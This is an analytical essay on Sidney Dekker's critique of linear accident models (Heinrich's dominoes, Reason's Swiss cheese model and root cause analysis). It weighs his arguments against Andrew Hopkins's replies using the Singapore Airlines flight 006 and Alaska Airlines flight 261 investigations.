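# Sidney Dekker's critique of linear accident models: dominoes, Swiss cheese and root causes

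## The models Dekker criticises: dominoes, Swiss cheese and root cause analysis

An accident model is a general idea of how accidents happen. Anyone who investigates a plane crash or a failed operation relies on one, usually without stating it, and uses it to decide where to look for causes. Sidney Dekker, a safety scientist at Griffith University in Brisbane, argues that the models in common use cannot account for the accidents that still occur in very safe industries such as commercial aviation. In *Why we need new accident models* (2004), he wrote that these models treat an organisation as a machine, so investigators look for the part that broke and the chain of cause and effect that followed. He traces this habit to Descartes and Newton and calls it Newtonian-Cartesian. The accidents that worry him come out of normal work. People short of time and money take many small steps, each reasonable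 at the time, that together move the organisation slowly towards the limits of safe operation. He calls this drift into failure.

Dekker studied psychology in the Netherlands and earned a doctorate in cognitive systems engineering at Ohio State University in 1996. According to his website, he became a full professor at Linköping University in Sweden in 2004, flew as a first officer on Boeing 737s from 2008, and founded the Safety Science Innovation Lab at Griffith University in 2012.

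### Heinrich's dominoes

Herbert William Heinrich was an assistant superintendent in the engineering and inspection division of the Travelers Insurance Company in Hartford, Connecticut. He reviewed 75,000 cases of injury and illness for his book *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). Safety+Health reports in *Examining the foundation* that about 12,000 came from insurance records and 63,000 from plant managers. The first of his ten "axioms of industrial safety" is that an injury always results from a completed sequence of factors, one of which is the accident itself. Heinrich therefore distinguished the accident, such as a fall from a ladder, from the resulting injury, such as a broken wrist.

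He pictured the sequence as five dominoes standing in a row. Bracco and Ivaldi (2023), in *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide...*, explain what each one stands for:

1. Social environment and ancestry: upbringing and inheritance, which may make a person stubborn or violent-tempered, or limit their schooling.
2. Fault of person: the resulting flaw of character or knowledge.
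3. Unsafe act, or mechanical or physical hazard: a worker stands under a hanging load, for instance, or takes the guard off a machine.
4. Accident: the load drops, or the machine catches someone.
5. Injury: the fracture or the cut.

The dominoes fall in a fixed order. Heinrich wrote in the 1941 edition that "the fall of the first domino precipitates the fall of the entire row". Andrew Hopkins (2023) quotes this passage in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, an essay defending James Reason, whose model comes next in this history.

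Heinrich reasoned that if someone takes one domino out, the ones before it can fall without causing the injury. He advised accident-prevention engineers to take out the middle one, the unsafe act or mechanical hazard, and to concentrate on the immediate reasons for it. Nobody in a factory can do much about a worker's ancestry, but a manager can fit a guard or stop people from walking under loads. Heinrich gave supervisors a large part in this work, since they could watch how people worked and correct them.

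He also admitted that real events seldom follow one another like falling dominoes. A person with inherited or acquired faults may still work safely, someone who breaks a safety rule may have no accident, and someone who falls may get up unhurt. "Many things may occur to break the chain," he wrote. Hopkins adds that Heinrich returned to the dominoes only once in the rest of the book, which is mostly about prevention. Even so, *Heinrich's Local Rationality* (Busch, 2019), a thesis on how later safety writers treat him, notes that his concepts still influence safety practice and theory. The row of dominoes has become the standard example of a sequential model, which explains an accident as a chain of events, each causing the next.

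### How the Swiss cheese model developed

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, became interested in accidents through everyday absent-mindedness. One afternoon in the early 1970s, he was making tea when his cat howled for food, and he put a large spoonful of cat food into the teapot. The slip interested him because it was not random. He had been doing two similar jobs at once and had swapped part of one for part of the other. Justin Larouzée and Jean-Christophe Le Coze (2020) tell this story in *Good and bad reasons* and describe how he began to record such errors and enlisted his wife and students. From this work he built a classification. In a slip or a lapse, the plan is sound, but the person carries it out wrongly or forgets a step. In a mistake, the plan itself is wrong. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule.

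During the 1980s a run of disasters shifted Reason's attention from individuals to organisations. Investigators of Bhopal, Chernobyl, the space shuttle *Challenger* and the *Piper Alpha* oil platform could not explain the accidents by pointing to an operator's mistake. In 1988 Reason, who had spent two years at medical school, borrowed an idea from medicine. He proposed that organisations carry "resident pathogens", weaknesses that do no harm by themselves for years. As with cancer or heart disease, an accident happens only when several factors combine, each of them necessary but none sufficient alone.

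Reason drew several hypotheses from the comparison. A system with more pathogens is more likely to have an accident. Complex systems have room for more pathogens, though a poorly defended simple system may be more vulnerable than a well-defended complex one. People high in the hierarchy can create more pathogens than people low in it. Inspectors can find pathogens before an accident, whereas the errors of front-line workers are hard to predict. He concluded that safety managers would do better to look for pathogens than to focus on individual errors, much as doctors check blood pressure and heart rate before a patient has a heart attack.

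The layers came from John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer whom Reason had met at a conference on human error in 1981. Nuclear engineers practise "defence in depth": they put several protections between a hazard and the public, so that if one fails another still stands. In 1987 Wreathall was staying with Reason, who was struggling with the book that became *Human Error* (1990). Reason felt that to understand what goes wrong he first had to say what ought to go right. On a paper napkin in a pub, Wreathall drew overlapping planes and Reason put holes in them. The planes stood for the parts of any productive organisation:

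- the senior people who make decisions;
- the managers of departments such as maintenance and training;
- the preconditions for work, such as trained staff and sound equipment;
- the work itself;
- the defences.

Rob Lee, then head of Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, suggested the Swiss cheese image in the early 1990s after looking at the round holes in one of Reason's published drawings.

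Reason kept redrawing the model through the 1990s. In a 1993 version he added a path from management decisions straight to the defences, because accident reports such as the one on *Challenger* had shown him that a catastrophe can happen without any error at the front line. A 1995 version ran from top to bottom, with double-headed arrows for feedback. He soon dropped it, though Larouzée and Le Coze later cited it as evidence that his thinking was systemic. His 1997 book, *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, contains two diagrams. The fuller one shows a row of failing barriers above a triangle. Inside the triangle, causes lead from the organisation through the local workplace to unsafe acts, and a separate route leads from latent conditions to the barriers, bypassing the front-line worker. The simpler one shows the slices with an arrow through the holes, and labels some holes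 as active failures and others as latent conditions, but doesn't show where either kind comes from.

The picture most people know appeared in the *British Medical Journal* in 2000. Reason simplified it for doctors, who knew less about the study of human error than aviation or nuclear specialists did. An arrow passes from "hazards" to "losses" through holes in a few slices. The drawing no longer marks which holes are active failures and which are latent conditions, and the article explains that distinction only in its text.

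### The parts of the model

In *Human error*, Reason (2000) defines an active failure as an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the patient or the system. Its effect on the defences is immediate and usually short-lived. His example is Chernobyl, where the operators broke plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another.

A latent condition is a weakness that designers, builders, procedure writers or senior managers created earlier, and it may go unnoticed for years. Reason first called these weaknesses latent errors or latent failures, but he changed the term on Wreathall's advice because a defensible decision can also create one. Some latent conditions make errors more likely at the workplace, through fatigue, time pressure or too few staff. Others leave a lasting gap in a defence, such as an alarm that nobody trusts or a procedure that nobody can follow. Reason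 compared active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming even as people swat them one by one, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed.

The holes in the model open, close and move, unlike those in real cheese. A hole in one slice normally causes no harm, because the next slice is solid at that point. An accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up and the hazard passes through all of them.

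*Swiss Cheese Model*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), lists some of the slices that help prevent surgery on the wrong part of the body: a convention for marking left and right on scans, a rule that someone signs the correct site when surgeon and patient first meet, and a check of the medical record against the mark in the operating room. Suppose a patient needs an operation on the left knee, and the referral letter in the record says so.

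The radiology department has recently bought new software and now labels its images in two different ways. The surgeon misreads the label and mistakes a scan of the left knee for one of the right. This first hole is mostly a latent condition. At the first meeting, the surgeon is an hour late because the clinic books more patients than it can see, and signs the right knee without asking the patient. Failing to ask is an active failure, and the overbooking that contributed to it is a latent condition. In the operating room, a nurse covering two theatres ticks the box for the final check without opening the record, and the surgeon operates on the right knee instead of the left.

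On another day, the surgeon might ask the patient or the nurse might open the record, and the mislabelled scan would harm nobody. The two labelling conventions could stay in use for years without anyone noticing the danger.

### Root cause analysis

Root cause analysis is the most familiar procedure for getting from an accident to a list of things to change. A root cause is the cause that investigators treat as the origin of the accident, and they stop looking when they reach it. In *Safety*, an article for a US Air Force base in Alabama, Maj. Sam Manno (2014) describes his safety office's job as finding the root cause, establishing why the accident happened, and helping put solutions in place so that it does not happen again.

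In a root cause analysis, a team interviews the people involved, collects the records and builds a timeline. It then picks the events that should have gone differently, asks why each occurred, and asks the same of every answer. For example, the surgeon opened the right knee because the signature was on it. The signature was there because the surgeon had misread the scan and did not ask the patient. The scan was easy to misread because the department had two ways of labelling images, and it had two because it had brought in new software without withdrawing the old convention.

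The team may stop here if it decides that this cause is basic enough to count as the root cause and practical enough to fix. Its report then recommends a single convention. The questions can also branch. A team that starts from the nurse's unopened record will arrive at staffing levels, and many teams report several root causes for one accident.

Root cause analysis suits a domino model well. Bracco and Ivaldi observe that an investigator can work back from the last tile to the underlying cause because dominoes fall in only one direction. They say the metaphor gave rise to diagrams, such as causal trees and event trees, that were the main tools of risk management for several decades. *Linear and Latent Failure Models*, a chapter in a textbook that Dekker co-wrote, likewise describes the root cause as a trigger at the start of the chain.

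Investigators also use the procedure with the Swiss cheese model. They ask how each defence failed and then why, and asking why tends to lead them from active failures to latent conditions. Manno recommends a four-layer version of the model for this purpose: organisational factors, unsafe supervision, preconditions and unsafe acts.

### Hollnagel's three classes

Dekker and many others use a classification of accident models from Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist and safety researcher. In *Barriers and Accident Prevention* (2004), Hollnagel compared three types of model, focusing mainly on how the choice of model determines what an analysis can achieve.

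| Class | How an accident arises | Where prevention goes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple linear, or sequential | Events follow one another in order and end in the accident | Removing causes from the sequence |
| Complex linear, or epidemiological | Latent conditions combine with unsafe acts along a line that ends in the accident | Strengthening the defences |
| Systemic | Causes and effects act on each other across a changing system | Monitoring performance, together with barriers |

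Heinrich's dominoes are the usual example of a sequential model. Hollnagel classed Swiss cheese as an epidemiological model. The medical label fits Reason's pathogens because a disease can also develop unnoticed until something local sets it off. "Complex linear" means that many factors contribute but still combine along a single path. Bracco and Ivaldi's example of a systemic model is Hollnagel's own functional resonance analysis method, in which an analyst maps how the activities in a system affect one another. The scheme has since become part of the training of safety professionals, and the historical survey in *Models of Causation* (2012), part of the Australian reference work OHS Body of Knowledge, starts from the same simple linear class.

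The chapter *What is Your Accident Model?* in Dekker's practical guide to human error also divides accident models into three types, the first two being the sequence-of-events model and the epidemiological model. Dekker takes the contrast between linear and systemic models from Hollnagel, and he classes Swiss cheese as linear, along with the dominoes. Nancy Leveson, another critic of Reason, goes further and calls Swiss cheese a domino model in different words, but Hopkins disagrees. In Larouzée and Le Coze's summary of Dekker's reasons, people who think in linear models assume that they can take a system apart, that its parts work independently, and that causes run in a line. A safety manager who makes those assumptions may check the quality of every component and never examine the system as a whole.

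## Causes and root causes: found or constructed?

Dekker set out those assumptions most fully with two colleagues from Stellenbosch University in South Africa, Paul Cilliers and Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr. Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr (2011), in *The complexity of failure*, attribute five beliefs to investigators who think in a Newtonian way:

- The parts explain the whole, so when a system fails, one of its parts must have failed.
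- Every effect has a cause, and the larger the effect, the larger the cause.
- People can foresee harm if they know enough and try hard enough.
- An investigator can start from the accident and trace the events backwards.
- One true account of the accident exists, and collecting more facts brings an investigator closer to it.

They reject all five and conclude that investigators construct causes, because investigators have to pick a few events out of an unlimited past and call them the ones that mattered. Hopkins disputes much of this in his 2023 essay, which responds to Dekker's later book, *Safety Differently* (2015). In that book, Dekker repeats the case against Newton and applies it to the Swiss cheese model.

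### Broken parts

After TWA 800, a jumbo jet, crashed off New York in 1996, investigators talked of finding the "eureka part", the one broken component that would explain the loss of the whole aircraft. Dekker and colleagues, who misnumber the flight as "TWA 200", write that investigators never found it. The example is weaker than it looks, because investigators did explain the crash without identifying such a part. In 2000 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the probable cause as an explosion of fuel vapour in the centre wing tank. The board thought a short circuit was the most likely source of ignition but could not be certain.

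Scott Snook studied a friendly-fire accident in which two US fighter jets shot down two US Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. He began by suspecting the pilots, the air controllers and the task force, but each time he came away "sympathetic and unnerved", because he could find nobody who had behaved abnormally. Dekker and colleagues infer that a system can fail while all its parts are working normally. They distinguish complicated things from complex ones. A jet airliner has a huge number of parts, but it is only complicated, because engineers can take it apart and put it back together. It becomes part of a complex system when airlines fly it with tired crews, uneven training and procedures that change in daily use.

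In the 2015 book, Dekker argues that people who separate mind from matter, as Descartes did, see only two possible culprits, the machine and the human. If the machine is sound, they settle on human error and stop. Hopkins replies that nobody using the Swiss cheese model properly would stop there. If an operator misread a dial, the analyst asks why, and may find that the dial was badly lit. Hopkins is right about Reason, who spent much of his career telling investigators to look behind the unsafe act. His reply doesn't address the Black Hawk shootdown, though. An analyst who keeps asking why still expects to find a weakness somewhere, but Snook found ordinary work at every level.

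### Large effects from small causes

Dekker takes Newton's third law of motion, that every action has an equal and opposite reaction, to imply that every effect needs an equal cause. He objects that in organisations small, banal decisions can end in disaster. Hopkins answers with the example of a gun. When someone pulls the trigger, the finger and the trigger press on each other equally hard, and the law covers only those two forces. The death that follows is far out of proportion to the pressure of the finger, which is consistent with Newton's physics.

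Hopkins is right about the physics, but people do hold the belief that Dekker is attacking, even if it doesn't come from Newton. Psychologists call it outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision more harshly the worse its result. Dekker and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up in 2003 after foam from its fuel tank had struck the wing. NASA managers, short of time and money, had gradually come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance matter and not a flight safety risk, which simplified the paperwork between flights. Anyone who judges that decision by the seven deaths will think it reckless, but at the time it may have looked no different from tens of thousands of others. Reason could have agreed with all of this, since he stopped speaking of "latent failures" because a defensible decision can create a hole.

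### Foresight and hindsight

In a negligence case, a court asks whether someone could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Dekker and colleagues compare this test to traffic laws that require drivers to go slowly enough to stop before any obstacle. Under such laws, any driver who hits something seems to have been going too fast. In a complex system, they argue, people can estimate how probable an outcome is but cannot know that it will happen. Afterwards, the outcome looks inevitable because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known.

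Hopkins accepts the criticism of hindsight when the aim is to blame someone. But he argues that investigators trying to prevent the next accident need hindsight to see what the people involved could not. This seems partly right. An investigator who learns afterwards that a valve was faulty should recommend replacing it. But hindsight can still bias investigators whose aim is prevention. An investigator who overestimates how obvious a warning was may recommend telling staff to be more careful, when a clearer warning would be the better remedy.

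### Necessary and sufficient causes

Dekker and his colleagues think that nobody can fully reconstruct an accident. By the time investigators arrive, the organisation has changed, partly because of the accident. Many of the influences on a decision, such as unwritten routines or a passing remark, leave no record. Anyone who writes down a sequence of events must choose which events to include, and Dekker and his colleagues see no objective way to choose. In *Safety Differently*, Dekker also doubts that retrospective analysis is useful, because the past does not entirely determine the future.

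Hopkins thinks this last argument confuses two kinds of cause. A sufficient cause guarantees the outcome as long as everything else stays the same, as the fall of the first domino guarantees the fall of the last. A necessary cause, or but-for cause, is a condition without which the accident would not have happened. Someone who knew all the sufficient causes could predict accidents, and Hopkins agrees that nobody can do this in a real workplace. Investigators who use the Swiss cheese model need only the necessary causes. They ask which barriers failed and whether the accident would still have happened if one of them had held. They can then recommend a repair without predicting anything.

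Every accident has an endless number of necessary causes. If an injured worker had stayed home that day, the injury would not have happened, but nobody learns much from that. Hopkins therefore wants investigators to focus on causes that someone can control.

This partly supports Dekker. Which causes can be controlled depends on who is reading the report, since an airline can rewrite a checklist but only an airport can install a light. So investigators choose among causes with a purpose in mind, but that doesn't mean they make the causes up. Whether an accident would have happened without a given condition is a matter of fact, even when there is too little evidence to settle it.

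### Singapore Airlines flight 006

On the night of 31 October 2000, as a typhoon approached Taipei, a Singapore Airlines Boeing 747 bound for Los Angeles began its take-off on the wrong runway. Controllers had cleared it for runway 05L, but the crew turned on to the parallel runway, 05R, part of which was closed for building work. The aircraft hit construction equipment, and 83 of the 179 people on board died.

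Dekker and colleagues start with a critical taxiway light that had burnt out, "and the story could stop there", they write. They then trace the causes further back. Taiwan is not bound by the airport design rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations body, because it is outside the UN. It is outside the UN because of its relations with China, which go back to the civil war between Mao's Communists and Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists. An investigator could stop at the bulb, the airport, ICAO or the 1940s, and nothing in the events themselves marks one of these as the root cause.

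In *Crashed on a Partially Closed Runway during Takeoff* (2002), Taiwan's Aviation Safety Council reports that its investigators found the light not working four days after the crash and could not determine whether it had been working on the night of the crash. A bigger fault was that the straight stretch of taxiway to the correct runway had only four green lights when it should have had sixteen. A much denser line of green lights curved onto runway 05R, and the captain followed it.

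Hopkins's test, applied to this crash, gives roughly these answers:

| Condition | Would the crash have happened without it? | Who could change it? |
|---|---|---|
| One dead light | Probably; the route would still have had only four lights, and this one may have been working | Airport maintenance staff |
| Too few lights on the correct route | Perhaps not | The airport |
| No barrier or clear warning at the start of 05R | Probably not | The airport, and ICAO, whose rules on such runways were unclear |
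| The crew did not confirm which runway they were on | Almost certainly not | Singapore Airlines, through training and checklists |
| Taiwan's exclusion from ICAO | Hard to tell; Taiwan could have followed the rules anyway | ICAO and its member states |
| The Chinese civil war | Nobody can tell | Nobody |

The bulb fails the test of necessity. The missing barrier and the crew's missing check both pass, but the test cannot show which is the root cause because it only establishes whether each condition was necessary.

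Taiwan and Singapore disagreed over this ranking. The Aviation Safety Council divided its main findings into probable causes, which had operated or almost certainly operated in the accident, and risks, many of which had made it more likely. The Taipei Times (2002) pointed out that seven of the eight probable causes concerned the pilots and the other was the weather. The council classed the airport's lights and signs as risks, along with the lack of a runway check in the airline's procedures and Taiwan's exclusion from ICAO. It reasoned that the airport's defects were not "sufficient" to have made the crew lose track of where they were.

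Singapore's Ministry of Transport called the report incomplete in *Singapore MOT's Comments to the Final Report of the Investigation*. It argued that proper lights and markings could have led the pilots to the right runway, and that a barrier would have prevented the take-off. Two other pilots had nearly made the same mistake, one of them the day before. The ministry did not mention the airline's missing check. It also argued that the airport's repairs after the crash proved that the defects had been major factors. This is poor reasoning, since a careful airport would fix them either way.

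In Hopkins's terms, Taiwan asked whether the airport's defects were a sufficient cause and Singapore asked whether they were a necessary one. Few single conditions in any accident would be sufficient to cause it. The two governments agreed that the crew had taken off from the wrong runway and that the airport fell short of international standards, but they disagreed about which of these facts to call causes. Each gave more weight to failures on the other's side.

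So Dekker has good evidence that investigators cannot rank causes neutrally. In the 2011 paper, he and his co-authors go further. They deny that every description is as good as any other, but hold that "there is no procedure for deciding which narrative is correct". Inspecting the taxiway was such a procedure, and it cast doubt on their own account of the bulb. They also reached the civil war by tracing causes backwards, which they describe as impossible. The official investigators, whom they might have expected to stop at a broken part, had already looked as far as Taiwan's diplomatic position, and the council recommended that ICAO consider admitting Taiwan as an observer.

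### Did Swiss cheese come from the dominoes?

Leveson wrote that Reason had "reinvented the domino model" with slices in place of dominoes. Hopkins's main answer is that the models differ because a domino is a sufficient cause, while a hole in a barrier is only a necessary one. A falling domino knocks over the next, but a failed barrier normally leaves the next one standing. Hopkins concedes in a footnote that barriers are often not independent and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest, but he does not count this against the model.

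Dekker made a narrower claim in *Pure Reason*, a tribute published in 2025 after Reason's death. He wrote that Reason's "unsafe acts", including the term itself, came "straight out of the Heinrich playbook", and that the dominoes had turned into slices of cheese. He is right about the term, since "unsafe act" appears on Heinrich's middle domino. He also describes unsafe acts as necessary to complete Reason's accident sequence, but from 1993 Reason drew a path that bypassed them.

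Some people who work with Reason's ideas also connect his model to the domino theories. *Human Error and General Aviation Accidents*, by US researchers who analyse crashes with a classification based on Swiss cheese, places Heinrich's axioms, Bird's later domino theory and Reason's model in a single sequential tradition. Hopkins is more convincing about what Reason meant, but Leveson and Dekker may still be describing fairly how some people read Reason.

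### What investigators do in practice

Dekker and colleagues cite Richard Holden's 2009 analysis of US aviation accidents from 1999 to 2006 as evidence that investigators stop at human error. Investigators attributed 96% of the accidents in large part to the flight crew, and in 81% they reported people as the only cause. Dekker and colleagues don't give the sample size. The percentages would fit as few as 27 accidents, a tiny fraction of the US total over those eight years, so they are a weak basis for a claim about aviation as a whole.

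Holloway and Johnson, in *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents*, got a very different result for an overlapping period. Each separately classified the causes in 114 major NTSB reports from 1996 to 2004, on aircraft, trains, ships, road vehicles, pipelines and hazardous materials. Only 15 or 16 reports, depending on who classified them, blamed individuals without citing an organisation, while between 33 and 40 blamed organisations without citing an individual. Nine of the 30 aviation reports cited individuals and no organisation, the most of any mode.

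The two analyses probably differ so much partly because Holloway and Johnson counted contributing factors along with probable causes. They also left out the NTSB's shorter accident briefs, so their result covers only the agency's most thorough investigations. The official "probable cause" is often narrower than the rest of a report. Aerossurance's *NTSB Probable Causes and Bad Apples (and the Bad Apple Index)*, a consultancy's informal tally of 17 reports published between 2016 and 2021, attributes about half of the probable causes to the crew. In one of these cases a board member, Robert Sumwalt, objected that a draft blaming the pilot pointed to "the last person who made the last mistake". He wanted the board to find the root cause, so for him, at least, looking for one was a way to avoid stopping at human error.

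Dekker's criticism fits health care better. The Joint Commission, which accredits more than 22,000 US health care organisations and programmes, has required root cause analysis of serious incidents since 1995. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* summarises a study in which Kellogg and colleagues found that root cause analysis most often led to more training and reminders about existing policy, and rarely to the redesign of a process.

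In England, the National Health Service has given up root cause analysis. According to NHS England's *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2022, updated September 2025), the method was meant to cover whole systems, but in practice it has prompted "simple linear cause-and-effect analysis" and brought too little improvement. The guide cites Peerally and colleagues' paper *The problem with root cause analysis* in support. Investigators now have to explore how several factors interacted, and to study everyday work as well as the incident. The standard tool has six headings: people, tasks, tools and technology, the organisation, the physical surroundings and the world outside. Under NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework*, which is compulsory for services on the NHS Standard Contract, hospitals no longer have to investigate every serious incident,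 but they must still investigate some, including deaths that were more likely than not due to problems in care.

Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, compared seven reports from before the change with seven from after it at one mental health trust. They scored each report from 0 to 2 on eight questions, such as whether the investigators involved the family and whether they treated human error as a symptom of a wider problem. The average rose from 1.09 to 1.73. This is limited evidence of improvement, because the scoring tool reflects the new framework's standards and the later reports dealt with a different mix of incidents.

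They also graded the recommendations by how well each was likely to prevent harm. The weakest grade covers measures that depend on staff behaving differently, such as training and revised procedures. Such measures made up 82% of the recommendations under root cause analysis and 89% under the new approach. The most common recommendation in both sets was to remind staff of an existing policy or standard.

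## Drift and emergence: accidents without an obvious broken part

Reminding staff of a policy prevents accidents only if the policy is safe. In the accidents that most interest Dekker, the accepted practice has become dangerous. He explains these accidents through emergence and drift, and his main example of both is the crash of Alaska Airlines flight 261.

### Emergence

Emergent behaviour comes from interactions between the parts of a system and is not found in any single part. In a traffic jam, for example, one driver brakes slightly, the driver behind brakes a little harder, and half a kilometre back the cars stand still. Every car works and every driver reacted sensibly, so inspecting the cars would not reveal the cause.

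Dekker (2011), in *Systems Thinking 1.0 and Systems Thinking 2.0*, argues that accidents in complex systems arise in the same way. An airline is complex, and not just complicated like its aircraft, because its people respond to what they can see from their own positions, and nobody knows the full effect of what they do. Outside pressures also keep changing the system, and earlier decisions limit later ones. Many investigators now look beyond the pilot or mechanic to managers and regulators. Dekker calls this "Systems Thinking 1.0" because they still produce a list of broken parts, even though the list is longer.

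### How drift works

Drift starts with scarcity. An airline that grounds its aircraft more often than its competitors loses money, so its managers look for maintenance that they can do less often. When they lengthen an interval, they see the saving at once but can't see how much safety they have given up, because the aircraft lands as it did before. Dekker calls this a feedback imbalance. Each uneventful month looks like evidence that the longer interval is safe, when luck or a generous original design may have prevented an accident.

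The new interval then becomes the standard for judging the next change. A manager who compares 1,200 hours with 1,000 sees a modest extension, and has no reason to compare it with the figure from twenty years earlier. Incident reports don't reveal the drift either, because people report departures from normal and the longer interval is now normal. Dekker builds on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* launch and on the work of Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher who described organisations migrating towards accidents under pressure to cut costs.

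### Alaska Airlines flight 261

On 31 January 2000, Alaska Airlines flight 261, an MD-83 flying from Puerto Vallarta to San Francisco and Seattle, crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. An MD-83's pilots keep the nose level by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. A motor turns a threaded rod, called a jackscrew, in a nut to raise or lower the stabiliser's front edge. The nut is made of softer metal than the screw, so the nut is what wears. On flight 261, the nut's thread had worn so thin that the screw sheared off what was left. The stabiliser jammed and later broke loose, and after two dives the aircraft hit the sea.

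The obvious broken part in this accident was the jackscrew nut, and Dekker chose the accident because he thinks the nut explains very little. Mechanics were supposed to grease the jackscrew and measure the nut's wear, and he wants to know how both protections became so weak. In his account, the greasing interval went from 300 flight hours in the mid-1960s to 700, 1,000, 1,200, 1,600 and finally about 2,550, an 8.5-fold rise. The interval between wear checks went from 2,500 hours to about 9,550, although the manufacturer had originally recommended 3,600.

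The accident report, NTSB's *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003), gives a less regular history of the greasing:

| Year | Alaska's greasing interval (flight hours) | Manufacturer's recommendation (flight hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 | 600–900 |
| 1987 | 500 | 600–900 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | 600–900 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 600–900 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 600–900 |
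| 1996 | about 2,550 | 3,600 |

The 300-hour greasing interval comes from a 1964 manufacturer's document, not from Alaska Airlines' own practice. If the move from 300 to 700 hours counts as the first step, that step was not small, since it more than doubled the interval. Alaska then shortened the interval in 1987, when Dekker says it rose to 1,000 hours, and doubled it a year later. His figure of 2,500 hours for the wear check is also doubtful. That was the time between major inspections in 1985, and Alaska measured the nut at every second inspection, so the wear-check interval was already 5,000 hours. From 1985 to 1996, the greasing interval rose about 3.6-fold and the wear-check interval nearly doubled.

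The largest single step came in 1996, when the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, raised its recommended greasing interval to 3,600 hours, at least four times the old figure. The industry group behind the change had extended a whole package of maintenance tasks without analysing each one, considering the earlier recommendation or consulting the design engineers. Alaska had exceeded the manufacturer's recommendation since 1988. It was now well within it, and used the new figure to justify extending its own interval to 2,550 hours. This is better evidence for Dekker than the small steps he emphasises, because people whose job was to keep the aircraft safe made the biggest change, and an airline that went only part of the way could think of itself as cautious.

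The feedback imbalance also fits this case. Before Alaska lengthened the time between major inspections in 1996, it reviewed the faults found on five aircraft. Because of those faults, it kept two other greasing tasks, on wing doors and elevator hinges, at shorter intervals. The jackscrew had no comparable record because mechanics did not have to record wear measurements within limits.

But Alaska did receive warnings. McDonnell Douglas wrote to airlines in 1984 and again in 1991 about nuts that had worn too fast, and both times repeated its advice to grease every 600 hours. The NTSB confirmed that Alaska's maintenance department had the 1991 letter, which also reported that the MD-80 operators surveyed greased every 804 hours on average. Alaska was then greasing every 1,200 hours, and three years later it extended the interval to 1,600. The manufacturer had asked airlines for their average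 wear rates in 1990, although Dekker writes that it "had expressed no interest" in the wear figures.

### What a list of holes leaves out

An investigator using the Swiss cheese model could attribute the crash to five holes. The first column below lists them, and the second shows how each hole formed and why it looked normal, which Dekker says such a list omits.

| Hole | How it formed and why it looked normal |
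|---|---|
| Greasing too infrequent | Each extension started from the last one, and by 1996 the manufacturer recommended an even longer interval |
| Wear checks too infrequent | Alaska set the interval in months, and its aircraft were flying more hours each month |
| Greasing done badly | Mechanics often worked outdoors at night from the basket of a lift truck, through a small access panel |
| Weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | A new inspection system introduced in 1998 left a short-staffed office less time to visit the airline |
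| No backup if the nut's thread failed | Designers assumed that one of its two thread spirals would always hold, but both wore together |

Dekker accepts that Reason's model identifies the holes "very well" but objects that it is static. It describes the defences at the moment they fail and leaves out the process that weakened them. An investigator who stops at the first column might recommend more frequent greasing. That would help, but the same committees could lengthen the interval again for the same sensible-looking reasons.

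The second column and most of Dekker's account of the drift come from the NTSB's report. He calls that report Newtonian because its conclusions list deficiencies. Yet the NTSB traced the intervals decision by decision and recommended that airlines justify any future extension of a critical task's interval with technical data. Investigators who look for broken parts can evidently find drift as well, though the Swiss cheese model doesn't prompt them to look for it.

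### Were any rules broken?

Dekker writes of the lengthening wear-check intervals that "no rules were violated, no laws broken." This is roughly right for the intervals themselves, which the FAA approved. By the 1990s the manufacturer recommended a wear check every 7,000 or 7,200 flight hours or every 30 months, whichever came first. Alaska Airlines used only the 30-month limit, which at its rate of flying meant about 9,550 hours between checks. The NTSB called this a poor maintenance decision and calculated that a check at the recommended number of hours would have taken place 1,800 to 2,000 hours before the crash.

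The sentence is wrong about maintenance at Alaska. The NTSB concluded that mechanics had missed at least one greasing or done it badly, and that insufficient lubrication had caused the wear. The mechanic who last greased the jackscrew thought the job took about an hour, but Boeing, which had taken over McDonnell Douglas, estimated four and a half. When investigators asked how he judged whether he had done the job properly, he answered, "I don't." The airline had also switched greases without the signatures its procedures required, although the new grease turned out not to have caused the wear. After the crash, FAA inspectors found that staff were not following company procedures and that the airline had not filled three senior posts required by federal rules.

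On 27 September 1997, staff at Alaska's base in Oakland measured the play between screw and nut at 0.040 inches, exactly the permitted limit. The day shift planned to replace the worn part. According to The Seattle Times' *Alaska Airlines worker wrote ‘panic’ near log entry on search for parts* (2000), John Liotine, a lead mechanic, had recommended this, and other mechanics overrode him. One of the people involved in the measurement told the NTSB that he had never seen a jackscrew so worn, even on aircraft three times as old.

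The airline had no replacement in stock. Two days later someone on the night shift wrote "continue parts ordering (PANIC)" in the log and noted that the planned departure looked doubtful. It is unclear what the writer meant by "panic". The following night another lead mechanic crossed out the plan, because 0.040 was within the limit, and ordered a new measurement. The result was 0.033 five times in a row, and the aircraft went back into service on 2 October. The NTSB later judged this kind of measurement unreliable. Alaska's only tool for it did not meet the manufacturer's specifications, but the investigators could not tell whether the tool had distorted the result.

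The episode partly supports Dekker. He accepts that someone may notice a problem, and asks why others are not persuaded. The written limit made it reasonable to disagree with Liotine, and the mechanic who overruled him could say he was following the rules. But it is hard to argue that the wear looked normal to everyone.

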